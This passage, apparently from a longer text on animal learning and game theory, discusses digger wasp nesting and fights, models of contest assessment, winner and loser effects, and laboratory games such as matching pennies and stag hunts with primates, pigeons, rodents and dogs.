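The first partner gains from the bias because the second learns to make up part of the shortfall. In this example, selection also reaches equilibrium at a bias of 0.4, although both partners then earn less than they would without the bias.

Leimar and McNamara think an unbiased animal is unlikely to learn to invest less for the same reason. It would have to connect a smaller investment now with its partner's larger investments many rounds later, and most animals learn such delayed connections poorly. Learning reaches an equilibrium for the costs the animal perceives, so selection can shift the equilibrium by distorting that perception. In simulations of pairs with varying ability, the average bias evolved to −0.49 on the model's scale, close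 to the predicted −0.50. Larger groups evolved weaker biases.

Selection can also favour learners that respond only weakly to differences in payoff. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* finds that this happens in some cases under several learning rules, especially in games with more than one equilibrium, where a less responsive player can end up at the equilibrium it prefers. An animal that appears to learn badly may therefore do well over a longer period.

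### Records that would tell the rules apart

Different learning rules can produce the same group averages, so researchers need records of what each animal chose, what it received and what it did next. These records would show how much weight an animal gives to older payoffs. Under a linear operator rule with a learning rate of 0.2, the last three payoffs from an option make up 20, 16 and 12.8 per cent of that option's current value, most recent first. A perfect memory rule weights all payoffs equally. A linear operator with a learning rate of 1 counts only the latest payoff, which makes it the closest to one-sample choice. However, a true one-sample learner would keep relying on its original trials, so it would not respond if the better option later became worse.

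An experimenter could distinguish the two main rules, the relative payoff sum and the linear operator, by temporarily withholding an option. Suppose a bird values the right feeder at 5 and the left one at 1, and the experimenter closes the right feeder for ten rounds while the left one pays one seed each time. With x at 0.8 and residuals of 1, a bird using the relative payoff sum would largely forget the right feeder and choose it only 21 per cent of the time when it reopened. A linear operator leaves the value of an untried option unchanged, so a bird using it and choosing in proportion to its values would pick the right feeder 83 per cent of the time. A one-sample learner that had found the right feeder better would always return to it.

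Learning rules can also be tested with rare, large rewards. *The role of beginner's luck in learning to prefer risky patches* (2013) describes house sparrows choosing between wells under green sand, which had a one-in-ten chance of containing about 80 seeds, and wells under yellow sand, which always contained one. Green wells held about eight times as many seeds on average, but a bird that tried each colour once would have only a 10 per cent chance of preferring green. After ten tries of each, that chance would rise to 65 per cent.

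The paper's title attributes some of the sparrows' preference for risky wells to beginner's luck. Ongoing learning could also explain this effect. After one early success, a bird with a learning rate of 0.2 that always chose the colour with the higher value would stop choosing green only after 13 empty wells in a row. A bird that began with several failures might abandon green before it found food there. Researchers would need to compare birds with the same early results and see whether later payoffs still changed their choices.

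The Norwegian feeders show that individual visits can be recorded automatically, but these tests would also need the number of seeds a bird ate on each visit, which the feeders did not measure. A complete record should also include what each bird could see. In Chimento, Alarcón-Nieto and Aplin (2024), *Immigrant birds learn from socially observed differences in payoffs*, birds that moved to a new environment learned from the payoffs they saw others receive. The basic forms of the relative payoff sum, the linear operator and one-sample choice use only the payoffs an animal receives itself.

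## Fights between animals: rules based on own effort and past wins

Two animals that want the same nest, mate or territory cannot both have it, whereas two ants that meet on a narrow path want much the same thing and only have to agree on a direction. Rivals still share an interest in avoiding a long fight, because it takes time and energy from both. The eventual loser would do better to leave at once, but she can do that only if she knows she will lose. How animals settle a conflict therefore depends heavily on what they can find out about the prize, their opponents and themselves.

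### Digging a burrow or entering one

Females of the great golden digger wasp, *Sphex ichneumoneus*, usually nest alone. Each digs a burrow, stocks it with four or five paralysed katydids (long-horned grasshoppers), lays an egg on top and seals the entrance. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, two females stock the same burrow. They are usually out hunting and seldom meet, but when they do they fight, and only one of them lays an egg there.

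In *Evolutionarily stable nesting strategy in a digger wasp* (1979), Jane Brockmann, Alan Grafen and Richard Dawkins studied why these wasps sometimes share burrows, using detailed records of individual females in two populations. Their first model had wasps either founding a burrow or joining a founder, and assumed that founders do better when joined. The records clearly contradicted this model. In their second model, a wasp either digs a burrow or enters an existing one. Diggers often have to abandon burrows that become temporarily unsuitable, and a wasp that later moves into one saves herself the digging. However, she cannot tell an abandoned burrow from one whose owner is out hunting, so two wasps sometimes end up sharing by accident, which benefits neither.

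In a 1989 note to *The Selfish Gene*, reprinted in *selfish gene menagerie* (2018), Dawkins explains how selection could keep digging burrows and entering existing ones in balance. As more wasps enter burrows, empty ones become scarce, and a wasp that enters is more likely to waste days stocking a nest in which another female lays the egg. If, to use invented numbers, digging yielded 1 egg per 100 hours, entering an empty burrow 1.5 and entering an occupied one 0.5, the two tactics would yield the same on average when half the burrows that wasps entered were empty.

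The quantitative predictions fitted the New Hampshire population very well but failed in Michigan. Individual wasps in New Hampshire both dug and entered, so the balance did not come from a mixture of specialists. The Michigan result is harder to interpret. A population may be away from equilibrium because its surroundings have changed, but if we explained every mismatch this way, no observation could count against the model.

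A good fit does not show whether selection or learning maintains the balance, and the same is true when Hawks occur at their predicted frequency. If the wasps learn, a wasp that returns to a shared burrow and finds it sealed should be more likely to dig next time.

### Fighting for her own katydids

In 1980 Dawkins and Brockmann examined the wasps' fights, which lasted from 2 to 16 minutes and often ended with the loser leaving for good. The wasp that had brought fewer katydids to the burrow was more likely to give up, even though the winner gets them all. For example, if wasp A had brought two katydids and wasp B three, A was more likely to give up, although both were fighting over the same five. A fight ends when one side leaves, so its length measures the loser's persistence, and this depended on how many katydids she had brought herself, not on how many the burrow contained. The evidence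 is limited because nine of the fights were over empty burrows.

This looked like what biologists call the Concorde fallacy. Coleman and Gross (1991), in *Parental Investment Theory*, define it as basing decisions on past investment instead of expected future benefits. The name comes from the supersonic airliner that the British government kept paying for, seemingly because it had already spent so much.

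Dawkins later defended the wasps, arguing that if a wasp cannot count the katydids in the burrow, the number she brought herself is a useful clue. Wasp B knows that the burrow has received at least three, while wasp A knows only of two. On average, a wasp that has brought more will be fighting over a fuller nest, so it makes sense for her to persist longer. The rule will sometimes mislead her, but she may have no better one.

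At least part of this explanation is plausible, since some digger wasps remember their own deliveries well. Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling* describes mothers that kept track of up to nine burrows, remembered how much food each larva had received and made errors in only 1.5 per cent of deliveries. This does not show whether a wasp can judge the size of a pile that another female has added to. Honeybees can learn to distinguish small numbers of objects, so at least some insects can judge quantity, but this may be difficult in a dark burrow.

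A second defence comes from Fagerström (1982), who argued in *Maternal Investment, Female Rivalry, and a Fallacy* that the wasps were not committing the fallacy. Coleman and Gross develop the same idea. An animal has limited time and energy to spend on reproduction. The more it has already spent, the less it has left for future offspring, and the more its present offspring are worth by comparison. Wasp B should then fight harder even if both wasps know that the burrow contains five katydids.

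The same problem affects experiments on birds. Suppose some females start with two eggs and others with four, and a researcher removes two eggs from each larger clutch. If the females that started with four then defend their nests more strongly against a dummy predator, this may look like the Concorde fallacy, because both groups now have two eggs to protect. But incubating four eggs may have used up more of a female's reserves and so reduced her expected success with later broods. Sargent and Gross write in *Parental investment decision rules and the Concorde fallacy* that past investment and expected benefits are "necessarily confounded" when reproducing now reduces a parent's expected future reproduction.

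The principle is sound, but the effect seems too small to account for the wasps. Suppose two wasps can each catch 20 katydids in their lives and are fighting over their first nest, which holds five. Wasp A brought two and has 18 left to catch, while wasp B brought three and has 17 left. The nest is worth 5/18 of A's remaining catch and 5/17 of B's, a difference of about 6 per cent, although B has brought 50 per cent more. Katydids caught for earlier nests would also count towards the 20, so an old wasp that had brought two to the nest should often fight harder than a young one that had brought three.

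Jokela and Vuorisalo (1992), in *How to Rescue the Concorde Fallacy*, proposed limiting the term "Concorde fallacy" to a single well-defined activity that an animal continues after its cost exceeds its benefit. Coleman and Gross replied that a definition ignoring later reproduction has little value in biology. They treat only some past costs as relevant. A male fish that has driven a predator from his young should take account of the energy he used, because he no longer has it. The risk of death he faced should not make him defend the young any harder, because that danger has passed.

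An experimenter could distinguish between the two defences by changing the supply of katydids. Secretly adding three to a burrow would make a wasp fight harder if she knew the total, but not if she relied on her own deliveries. Leaving paralysed katydids where a wasp could easily collect them would raise her deliveries without much hunting. She should then fight harder if she uses deliveries to estimate the nest's value, but not if she responds to the effort she has spent.

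The value of future reproduction also helps to explain fights to the death. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, give the example of newly emerged honeybee queens, at most one of which can inherit the colony. A losing queen has no prospect of reproducing later, so she gains nothing by withdrawing. Male fig wasps fight dangerously over females that emerge in the same fig, and injuries are more severe in species where fewer females emerge.

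### What a fighter has to know

The digger wasps differed in how much they had invested. In many other contests, the prize is worth about the same to both animals and the main difference is fighting ability, which biologists call resource-holding potential and usually estimate from body size. Briffa and Elwood (2009), in *Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests*, compare three models of how the loser decides to stop:

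| Model | When the loser gives up | Effect of a stronger loser | Effect of a stronger winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energetic war of attrition | The cost of her own effort reaches a limit | Longer fight | Longer fight, if any effect |
| Cumulative assessment | Her effort and the damage she suffers together reach a limit | Longer fight | Shorter fight |
| Sequential assessment | She judges that her opponent is stronger | Longer fight | Shorter fight |

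In the first two models, an animal needs to sense only its own state. In the second, the opponent's blows affect the animal as tiredness does. Only sequential assessment requires information about the opponent's ability relative to the animal's own. The fighters gather this information gradually, as in repeated statistical sampling, and unequal opponents can end the fight early.

Fights are usually shorter when the opponents differ more in size. For years, biologists used this pattern to test for sequential assessment, but it can arise even if the animals do not compare themselves with their opponents. If the length of every fight were proportional to the loser's size and the winner had no influence, fights between animals of very different sizes would still tend to be short, because the loser would usually be small. With sizes spread evenly and pairs formed at random, the correlation between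 size difference and fight length would be −0.5. The correlation between the winner's size and fight length would be +0.5, because small winners can only have beaten even smaller losers.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by analysing winners and losers separately. Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?*, by Gareth Arnott and Robert Elwood, gives the example of stalk-eyed flies. An early study of size differences concluded that males compare eye stalks. A new analysis of the same data found that fights lasted longer when the loser was larger, but that the winner's size made no difference. Males of the orb-weaving spider *Metellina mengei* stretch out their long front legs side by side as if measuring each other, but the winner's size does not affect how long they fight either.

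When fights are shorter against larger winners, the loser may have assessed its opponent, or it may simply have been hurt faster. Suppose an animal gives up when its combined fatigue and injury reach K, its own effort adds c a minute, and its opponent's attacks add d a minute. The fight then lasts K/(c + d) minutes. With K at 60 and c at 2, it lasts 30 minutes against a harmless opponent and 10 minutes against one whose attacks add 4 a minute, even though the loser has assessed neither opponent.

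Arnott and Elwood suggest staging fights between animals of equal size. If each fighter has its own limit, two large animals should fight for longer than two small ones, whereas sequential assessment predicts no difference because neither pair has a stronger member. But the test can fail if large animals also do more damage. If K and d are both proportional to size, doubling the size of both animals in the example above lengthens the fight from 10 minutes to only 12. If their own effort adds nothing towards the limit, both fights last 15 minutes, which would look like sequential assessment.

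Changes in intensity during a fight provide further evidence about which model applies. Under sequential assessment, fights should become more intense from one phase to the next but stay constant within each phase. The other models allow intensity to rise or fall within a phase. Briffa and Elwood note that male fallow deer make fewer jumping clashes as their fights go on, which fits models based on the animals' own costs better than it fits sequential assessment.

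In most of the recent examples that Arnott and Elwood mention, animals rely on information about themselves, but no single rule applies to all species or even to all fighters within a species. Moore et al. (2008) studied two species of fig wasp that live in the same kind of fig. In one, males fought until the loser reached a limit that increased with body size. In the other, there were signs that males assessed each other before fighting. When hermit crabs fight over a shell, the attacker seems to learn little about the defender, but the defender responds to how the attacker fights. Pigs can assess each other, but they need experience of contests to do it well. Piglets that had mixed with another litter before weaning had shorter fights with strangers later.

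### Does assessing an opponent require complex thought?

Elwood and Arnott (2012), in *Understanding how animals fight with Lloyd Morganʹs canon*, argue that most animals probably cannot compare their own ability with an opponent's. Lloyd Morgan's canon is the principle that we should not credit an animal with a complex mental process if a simpler one explains its behaviour. They add that an animal may not be able to perceive its own display as its opponent does, which would make a direct comparison impossible. In their view, an animal's motivation to fight is just the sum of many separate influences.

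In *Assessments of fighting ability need not be cognitively complex*, Fawcett and Mowles (2013) reply that very simple mechanisms can make an animal sensitive to its own ability and its opponent's. They expect species to vary continuously in how much they use each kind of information, and individuals to change their use of it with age, role and the stage of the fight. They also doubt that correlations between size and fight length can distinguish the forms of assessment.

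The disagreement is partly about what counts as assessment. Suppose an animal's readiness to continue is

M = a × (own energy) − b × (force of the opponent's pushes),

and it leaves when M falls below zero. This is a sum of separate influences, as Elwood and Arnott propose. It also makes the animal leave sooner when its opponent is stronger relative to itself, which is all that sequential assessment needs to save time and energy. The animal does not have to represent two abilities and compare them. Arnott and Elwood's suggestion that brain complexity determines which kind of assessment a species uses is therefore less secure than their examples make it seem. Sea anemones appear to use only their own state and cuttlefish appear to assess opponents, but the difference may lie in what the animals can sense.

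Simple rules can also work badly for the species that use them. In staged fights between male Mediterranean field crickets, the heavier male lost 30 per cent of the time, even when the difference in weight was large. The length of the antennal fencing that begins a fight did not depend on the difference in weight, although fencing seems to give the males an ideal opportunity to measure each other.

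### Fights over territory

Whatever rule an animal uses, it may not be well adapted to local conditions. Females of the desert spider *Agelenopsis aperta* fight over web sites. Hammerstein and Riechert (1988) estimated how many eggs a spider stood to gain or lose in these fights and calculated the ESS for two populations. In dry grassland in New Mexico, good sites are scarce, so fighting hard for one can be worthwhile, and the spiders' behaviour broadly matched the prediction. Beside a stream in Arizona, food and sites are much more plentiful, so an intruder should usually withdraw and look elsewhere, but the spiders there fought more than the ESS predicted.

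Riechert proposes that spiders from the surrounding dry country keep moving in and breeding with the local ones. Selection may favour more peaceful behaviour beside the stream, but the immigrants bring back genes suited to harsher conditions. The stream population also departs from predictions for traits other than fighting. This supports the explanation, because an error in the model of contests would not explain those other departures. If Riechert is right, the stream spiders should become less aggressive over several generations once immigration stops.

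The mismatch also suggests that learning does little to correct inherited behaviour in these spiders. A spider that learned from its fights might find that they were not worthwhile, but *Agelenopsis* lives for only a year, and a payoff in eggs comes too late to learn from.

Male speckled wood butterflies, which wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor, seem to make more use of experience. In a large outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near a patch persisted for longer and won more often. A male thus seems to fight partly according to his past success at a patch, which is a reasonable guide to his future success there. An earlier experiment, described by Leimar and McNamara, had suggested that the males follow a convention that the current owner wins. A researcher netted the owner of a patch, waited for another male to take over and then released the first,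 and the new owner always won. But in later observations, owners that left for a while of their own accord usually recaptured their patches when they returned.

### Winners, losers and learned rank

An earlier fight can also affect the next one directly. *Winner and Loser Effects and Social Rank in Humans* (Smith and Dukas, 2024) notes that in many animals the winner of one fight is more likely to win later ones, while the loser is more likely to lose again. Biologists call these winner and loser effects, but they are easy to confuse with differences in strength. If the stronger animal always wins and opponents are chosen at random, the winner of one fight has a two-in-three chance of winning its next, even if the first fight has no effect on it. Researchers therefore need to assign wins and losses themselves, for instance by pairing an animal with an opponent that is certain to beat it.

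One defeat could lead to another by injuring or exhausting the loser, lowering its estimate of its own strength, or directly reducing its willingness to fight. Field crickets provide evidence against injury or exhaustion as the explanation. A beaten male normally avoids fighting for hours, but Hofmann and Stevenson reported in 2000 that he soon becomes aggressive again if someone makes him fly. Flying would hardly heal an injury or restore his energy. It is also unlikely to teach him that he is stronger than he thought, so his reluctance may be a temporary state rather than the result of a lower estimate of his strength.

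In 2021 Olof Leimar published a model in which winner and loser effects result from learning. Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, extend it to contests with lasting damage. Members of a group meet in pairs, and in each round both choose whether to be aggressive or submissive. Animal i's preference for aggression towards animal j is

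l = fθᵢ + (1 − f)θᵢⱼ + γξ,

and its probability of being aggressive is 1/(1 + e^(−l)). The weight θᵢ represents what it has learned about fighting in general, and θᵢⱼ what it has learned about this opponent. The term ξ is an imperfect observation of their relative strength, and γ determines how much this matters. The number f, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the animal generalises from one opponent to others.

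The weights change through actor-critic learning, the method Leimar and McNamara used in their model of joint projects. One part, the critic, estimates the expected reward, and the other, the actor, adjusts the animal's choices when the result differs from that estimate. Leimar and McNamara compare the critic's updates to signals from dopamine neurons, which seem to register the difference between expected and actual rewards.

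When both animals are aggressive, each receives the value it places on acting aggressively, minus a penalty that averages roughly e^(qⱼ − qᵢ), where qᵢ is its own fighting ability and qⱼ is its opponent's. If that value is 1, fighting an equal opponent yields about zero, fighting one that is weaker by 0.5 yields 0.39, and fighting one that is stronger by 0.5 yields −0.65. The weaker animal gradually learns to submit without having to work out who is stronger.

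The parameter f turns this into a loser effect. If an animal starts with an even chance of being aggressive and a series of bad rounds lowers both weights by 2, its chance of being aggressive towards the same opponent falls to 12 per cent. Its chance of being aggressive towards a stranger that looks equally strong falls to 40 per cent if f is 0.2 and 17 per cent if f is 0.8. If f were zero, the animal would learn only about individual opponents, and there would be no loser effect.

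Leimar and Bshary let the learning traits evolve in 2,000 simulated groups of eight. The groups formed stable hierarchies in which stronger animals tended to rank higher. Nearly all pairs settled which animal was dominant in their first contest, and fighting harmed low- or middle-ranking animals most. Loser effects were stronger when animals could obtain more of their reproductive success without competing for rank. Leimar and Bshary interpret this as a way for weaker animals to opt out of the competition. An animal that stops fighting after one defeat may therefore be following a sensible learning rule, even though it has learned little about its other opponents.

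Evolution may produce little generalisation. In one of six cases simulated in *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, f averaged about 0.08. With that value, the bad rounds in the example above would leave a 46 per cent chance of aggression towards a stranger, a loser effect too small for most experiments to detect. Members of a population may also evolve different learning rules. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* finds that selection can favour learners with different biases in Hawk-Dove games as well as in foraging games.

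These models show that learning can produce a hierarchy, but a hierarchy is weak evidence of any particular kind of learning. Many animal groups have a linear order, in which the top animal dominates all the others, the second dominates all but the first, and so on. Some biologists attribute this to transitive inference, in which an animal that sees A beat B and B beat C concludes that A would beat C. In *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure*, van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022) examine a simpler explanation with a simulation in which each win makes another win more likely, and hierarchies emerge without any inference. Dehnen, Arbon and colleagues list winner and loser effects as one of five well-studied influences on rank, alongside others such as physical differences and the history between two opponents, and note that little is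 known about how these influences combine.

*Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies* (2018) used records of who attacks whom and found that in 133 groups, or 77 per cent of those studied, animals directed aggression at lower-ranking members without distinguishing among them. In another 38 groups, they concentrated either on rivals just below them or on much weaker animals, which requires more information about rank. Groups of the same species sometimes followed different patterns, so the rule an animal uses in a fight may depend as much on its group as on its species.

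## Laboratory games with primates, birds and other vertebrates

Biologists who watch animals fight usually have to estimate what each one stands to gain. In the laboratory, experimenters set the payoffs in food, drink or tokens, and can give animals the same games that economists give people. They can also control whether an animal sees its partner's choice before making its own.

### Matching pennies

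In matching pennies, two players choose left or right at the same time. The Matcher wins if they choose the same side, and otherwise the Mismatcher wins. The other player can exploit any preference for one side, so the only Nash equilibrium is mixed.

In 2014 Martin, Bhui and colleagues, in *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, reported giving the game to six chimpanzees at Kyoto University, in pairs of mother and offspring. The chimpanzees touched squares on separate screens, which revealed the opponent's choice only after both had chosen, and the winner received apple cubes. The three versions of the game differed only in what the Matcher could win. The table shows the size of those rewards, worked out from the Nash predictions, and how often Mismatchers went right:

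| Matcher's reward on left, compared with right | Nash equilibrium | One-sample equilibrium | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Three times as large | 75% | 56% | 73% |
| Four times as large | 80% | 56% | 79% |

The versions differ only in the Matcher's rewards, but at the Nash equilibrium only the Mismatcher's behaviour changes. In the last version, if the Mismatcher goes right 80 per cent of the time, the Matcher wins one unit on 80 per cent of her right choices and four units on 20 per cent of her left choices, so both sides give her the same average reward. At equilibrium, she still goes right half the time. The chimpanzees came very close to this pattern in both roles.

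One-sample players would behave differently. Let p and q be the chances that the Matcher and the Mismatcher go right. In the two unequal versions, a one-sample Matcher prefers right if her trial of left loses and her trial of right wins, and half the time if both lose. The Mismatcher's rewards are equal on both sides, so the equations are

p = q² + q(1 − q)/2 and q = 1 − p.

For players who try each side once, the solution is p = 0.44 and q = 0.56. It is the same for both versions because these players respond only to the ranking of the payoffs. The chimpanzees responded to the size of the payoffs, so they must have used more experience than one trial of each side.

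Two groups of people played the third version. Sixteen Japanese students played 200 rounds in each role on touch screens, and 12 men from the village of Bossou in Guinea used bottle caps to play 100 rounds for sums that were large by local standards. The people's choices differed from the Nash frequencies by 13.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.0 points for the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees were also closer to the Nash frequencies than the people were when Martin and colleagues counted only the chimpanzees' first 400 trials.

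They tentatively suggest that chimpanzees are at least as good as people at this kind of competition. Young chimpanzees practise competing constantly, and humans may have lost some memory for patterns during evolution to make room for language. However, the chimpanzees had taken part in many earlier experiments. If they played the other two versions first, they had also practised matching pennies a lot before their first 400 trials of the third.

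Experiments with pigeons make it seem less likely that chimpanzees have a special ability to reach Nash equilibrium. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) approach Nash equilibrium in experimental Matching Pennies competitions*, Sanabria and Thrailkill (2009) had already found that pigeons come close to equilibrium. In *Like chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), pigeons (Columba livia domestica) match and Nash equilibrate*, Hachiga, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) gave pairs of pigeons the same games the chimpanzees had played, and the pigeons also reached equilibrium.

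### Reaching an equilibrium without reasoning

The pigeons also obeyed the matching law, choosing each side in proportion to the food it had brought them. In matching pennies, this is enough to produce the Nash equilibrium. Suppose the Matcher wins a on the left and b on the right. Her income from the right is pqb and her income from the left is (1 − p)(1 − q)a, so matching requires

p/(1 − p) = pqb/[(1 − p)(1 − q)a].

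Her own choices cancel out, leaving

qb = (1 − q)a,

which is the condition for the Mismatcher's mixture at the Nash equilibrium. If the Mismatcher also matches, the same calculation gives the Matcher's mixture. Each bird only has to follow its own food, provided both keep using both sides.

This also explains why changing the Matcher's rewards changes the Mismatcher's behaviour. When the Matcher's reward on the left grows, the Matcher goes there more often. The Mismatcher then wins more often on the right and moves there, until the Matcher wins so rarely on the left that the larger reward no longer makes that side better. Neither player has to know what the other wins. Hachiga and colleagues simulated a simple learner that obeys the matching law in ordinary choice experiments, and it too reached the equilibrium.

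An animal can choose its options at the equilibrium frequencies and still play badly. One that alternated between left and right would choose each side half the time but lose every round to an opponent that noticed the pattern. Two learners may also take turns exploiting each other, so that their choices shift around the equilibrium but average close to it over a session.

Pigeons also reach mutual defection, the equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Prisoner's dilemma and the free operant* (2023), pairs of pigeons drifted towards it, and did so again after the experimenter swapped the functions of the two keys. Showing one pair their partner's choices had little lasting effect. *Game theory without theory* describes similar experiments with pigeons and people and attributes the results to reinforcement, the tendency to repeat actions that bring rewards.

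### Monkeys against a computer that looks for patterns

Researchers can use a computer opponent to test whether an animal's choices are unpredictable as well as balanced. Daeyeol Lee and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to play matching pennies by looking at one of two targets on a screen. They described the experiments in two papers, Lee, Barraclough and Conroy (2004), *Prefrontal cortex and decision making in a mixed-strategy game*, and Lee, Conroy and colleagues (2004), *Reinforcement learning and decision making in monkeys during a competitive game*. A monkey received a drop of juice if it chose the same target as the computer, whose choice appeared only after the monkey had chosen.

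The computer played in three ways. It began by choosing at random. It then used the monkey's earlier choices to predict the next one, looking for an overall preference and for patterns over up to four rounds. If it found that the monkey was 70 per cent likely to choose right, for example, it chose right itself with a probability of only 30 per cent. Finally, it also searched for patterns involving the monkey's past rewards. Harré (2018), in *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games*, gives the number of games as 28,000 to 70,000 per monkey against each of the two pattern-seeking versions. The table gives the range for three monkeys, from Soltani, Lee and Wang (2006), in *Neural mechanism for stochastic behaviour during a competitive game*:

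| Computer's method | Monkey chose right | Monkey copied the computer's last choice | Monkey won juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33–90% | 51–67% | 49–50% |
| Looks for patterns in choices | 49–51% | 63–73% | 49–50% |
| Looks for patterns in choices and rewards | 47–49% | 53–57% | 47–48% |

All three monkeys favoured one side when the computer chose at random, which was its Nash strategy. This did not lower their win rate, because any choice wins half the time against a random opponent. When the computer began to exploit patterns in their choices, they quickly began to choose the two sides almost equally often. Against the most demanding version of the computer, their win rate was only two or three percentage points below that of a perfectly random player.

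The third column also measures a strategy called win-stay, lose-switch. A monkey wins when it chooses the same target as the computer, so staying after a win and switching after a loss both mean copying the computer's last choice. If the computer has been choosing at random, the copying monkey's choices also look random. The version that ignored rewards therefore could not detect this strategy, and the monkeys gradually used it more. They used it less once the computer took rewards into account.

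Soltani and colleagues examine a reinforcement model that Lee's group had fitted to these choices. The monkey keeps a value V for each target, which it updates after every round:

V(t + 1) = αV(t) + Δ.

The memory factor α makes old experience fade. For the target the monkey chose, Δ is Δ₁ if it won and Δ₂ if it lost, and for the other target it is zero. The probability of choosing right is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(V_right − V_left))).

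Against a random opponent, such a learner uses both targets equally in the long run only if

(1 − α)/(Δ₁ + Δ₂) ≥ 1/4,

provided the sum of Δ₁ and Δ₂ is positive. Otherwise a small preference feeds on itself, because choosing a target makes it more attractive on average. The fitted values for the three monkeys were 0.23, 0.10 and 0.23, all below the threshold. They imply that the monkeys would settle on their favourite side about 72, 99 and 75 per cent of the time, while the actual figures were 70, 90 and 67 per cent. The agreement is encouraging, but two of the monkeys are so close to the threshold that a small error in the estimates could remove the predicted bias.

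Soltani and colleagues also built a network of 2,000 simulated neurons that learned from rewards. It chose almost randomly against the exploiting computer, even if it began with a preference for one side. To explain why copying increased over many days, they added a slower process that adjusts how the network learns so as to gain more reward. A monkey can therefore become unpredictable without intending to, because its opponent punishes each pattern in its choices.

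Harré reanalysed the monkeys' choices and found no clear evidence of win-stay, lose-switch. In that analysis, the monkey's last reward was the best single predictor of its next choice, while the computer's last choice predicted little. This is hard to reconcile with copying rates of up to 73 per cent in the same experiment. Harré also found that the monkeys used a little information from before the previous round, as would a learner whose values fade gradually.

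Rodents can play against similar computer opponents. Wang and Kwan (2023), in *Competitive and cooperative games for probing the neural basis of social decision-making*, report that rats kept up their winnings against increasingly demanding programs by becoming less predictable. In *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game*, mice licked a left or right spout for water while playing against the same program that had been the monkeys' most demanding opponent. The mice needed about four weeks just to learn to wait for the signal to lick. Wang and Kwan fitted similar learning models to mice and macaques and found that the most recent reward influenced the mice more strongly, whereas the macaques took several earlier rounds into account.

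Macaques do less well when the equilibrium requires them to choose one option more often than the other. In an uneven version of matching pennies, they chose the favoured side less often than the equilibrium predicts. Dorris and Glimcher had monkeys play an employee who can work for a guaranteed reward or shirk and risk an inspection. The Nash equilibrium predicts more shirking when inspections are expensive for the employer. According to Wang and Kwan, the monkeys worked more than predicted when inspections were expensive and shirked more than predicted when they were cheap. Both errors would bring their choices closer to an even split, as random noise would.

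### Stag hunts with and without a view of the partner

Unlike opponents in matching pennies, partners in a stag hunt, also called the Assurance game, can both gain by coordinating. In the animal versions, "hare" is a small reward that a player can get alone, and "stag" is a larger one that players get only if both choose it. Both choosing stag and both choosing hare are equilibria. If a stag is worth four hares, an animal that averages its results should prefer stag once its partner chooses it more than a quarter of the time, whereas a one-sample learner prefers stag only if its single attempt at it succeeded.

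In 2011 Sarah Brosnan and colleagues gave this game to capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and people, who exchanged tokens for rewards and had to discover the payoffs for themselves. Wallner Werneck Mendes, Cimarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Pet dogs prefer to work alone*, give the number of pairs that coordinated on stag:

| Players | Pairs tested | Pairs that coordinated on stag |
|---|---|---|
| Capuchins | 6 | 1 |
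| Chimpanzees with much experience of testing | 4 | 2 |
| Chimpanzees at another centre | 10 | 0 |
| People | 25 | 5 |

The success rates for the three species are 17, 14 and 20 per cent, which are too close to rank the species from these counts. The two groups of chimpanzees appear to differ more, but if the centre had no effect, both successful pairs would still come from the smaller group about 7 per cent of the time. The length of testing may also matter. Only one of four capuchin pairs found the better equilibrium in sessions of 40 trials, but all four found it when they played several blocks of 60 trials over two hours a day.

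The species differed more clearly when researchers hid the partner's choice. Martínez, Schöndorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Some dogs can find the payoff-dominant outcome in the Assurance game*, report that capuchins had succeeded by copying their partners' choices and failed when they could not see them. Rhesus macaques chose stag together whether or not they could see each other's choices, but they may not have been predicting their partners. When a later experiment replaced the partner with a computer whose rate of choosing stag varied from zero to 100 per cent, people adjusted to the computer, while the macaques kept choosing stag. Two animals that simply prefer the larger reward will both choose stag every time, without taking account of each other.

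Chimpanzees have done much better in tasks that resemble real foraging. In Bullinger, Wyman and colleagues (2011), *Coordination of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) in a Stag Hunt Game*, each chimpanzee was already eating a low-value food when a better one appeared that two animals had to retrieve together. A chimpanzee that went for it alone lost both. Pairs coordinated on the better food 91 per cent of the time, although the researchers had first taught them how each option worked. The partners could see each other in one condition and had a barrier between them in another. Martínez and colleagues describe one chimpanzee consistently moving first in such tasks and the other following.

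Duguid and colleagues (2014) compared chimpanzees with young children in *Coordination strategies of chimpanzees and human children in a stag hunt game*. Pairs of both species chose the stag together more than 90 per cent of the time when the hare was worth little and they could easily watch their partner. When the hare was worth more and watching was harder, chimpanzees were less willing to leave the hare. A learner should also need a more reliable partner before giving up a better hare. The researchers changed the reward and the view together, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

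### Dogs that cooperate and dogs that give up

In Vienna, Martínez and colleagues also tested the game with 11 pairs of pet dogs, each pair from the same household. Each dog could pull a tray with a modest reward by itself, or both could pull a shared tray with a better reward. One dog started a second earlier, so its partner could see where it was going.

Four pairs chose the shared tray consistently in both sessions. Six other pairs kept going to the same side of the room after the researchers swapped the trays. The last pair cooperated in the first session but stopped after one dog growled at the other. Across all pairs, the second dog was more likely to choose the shared tray if the first had done so. Some of this agreement could come from two dogs preferring the same side. Copying would explain the rest, even if neither dog understood why it needed a partner.

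In the 2026 study, Wallner Werneck Mendes and colleagues tried to remove these shortcuts. They rotated the platform holding the trays before each trial, and required one dog to pull a rope while the other pulled a drawer with its paw. The dogs could still see each other. Of the 23 pairs, 11 could get sausage only by cooperating and a lesser treat by working alone. The other 12 could get the better food either way. Each pair played six sessions of 30 trials. In both groups, the two dogs in a pair both chose the cooperative table in only about 5 per cent of trials. The second dog's choice did not depend on the first dog's.

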